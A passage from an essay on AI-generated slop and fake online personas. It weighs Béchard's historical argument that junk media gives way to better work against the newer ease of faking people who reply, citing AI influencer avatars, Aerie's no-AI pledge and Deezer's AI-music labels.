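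None of these figures measures whether people trust real things less. The clearest example of that distrust is in StationLM's *Your Favorite Influencer Might Be AI* (2026), a machine transcript of an Atlantic podcast. It mentions a "proof-of-life" video that Benjamin Netanyahu posted after people claimed to have spotted a sixth finger in footage of him and decided that it was AI. Tiffany described the same uncertainty in 2021, when a reader couldn't tell who was behind a pink orb, but now even a video of someone's face doesn't settle the question.

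### The Grub Street objection

In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, Deni Ellis Béchard argues that AI slop fits an old pattern, in which a new tool makes publishing cheap, somebody fills the market with junk, and audiences learn to want something better. The printing press brought cheap ballads that people sang in alehouses. In 18th-century London, the hack writers of Grub Street wrote whatever would sell, and Samuel Johnson and Jonathan Swift wrote for that market too. By 1908, about 8,000 five-cent movie theaters were showing films nonstop, many of them terrible, and the film industry grew out of these theaters.

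The argument is a good reason not to panic about bad songs or pictures of crab Jesus. It also suits Tiffany, who has spent much of her career taking supposedly worthless culture seriously. But it applies less well to fake people, because AI has made it easy to imitate someone who replies. A Grub Street hack could invent a letter from a satisfied customer, but he couldn't answer thousands of readers, each in a different voice. Martin Vassilev could sell 15 million YouTube views in 2018 because faking a view doesn't require writing anything.

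Influencers show how this affects prices. On the podcast, the New York Times reporter Tiffany Hsu described an AI-generated "Amish" mother who warns her more than 300,000 followers against supermarket rotisserie chicken. A supplement seller pays other people to create avatars like her to promote his products. He can try many versions of the same pitch without hiring a studio or sending anyone samples. Béchard accepts part of this reply, writing that slop now costs almost nothing to make but takes up everyone else's attention and leaves them in doubt.

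Audiences are adapting to some extent. When the clothing brand Aerie promised never to use AI-generated bodies, the announcement became its most popular post of the year. Other people don't seem to mind AI-generated content. Hsu also described an openly AI-generated fitness influencer with nearly 400,000 followers.

Adapting is much harder for people who mind AI content but can't recognize it, and listeners who can't pick out an AI song by ear will need a label. Deezer already labels AI music, which it finds by running a detector on uploads, and it plans to let users exclude that music from their searches by the end of 2026. Reddit users have no such label to show whether a stranger who replies with a story about being raped is a person.
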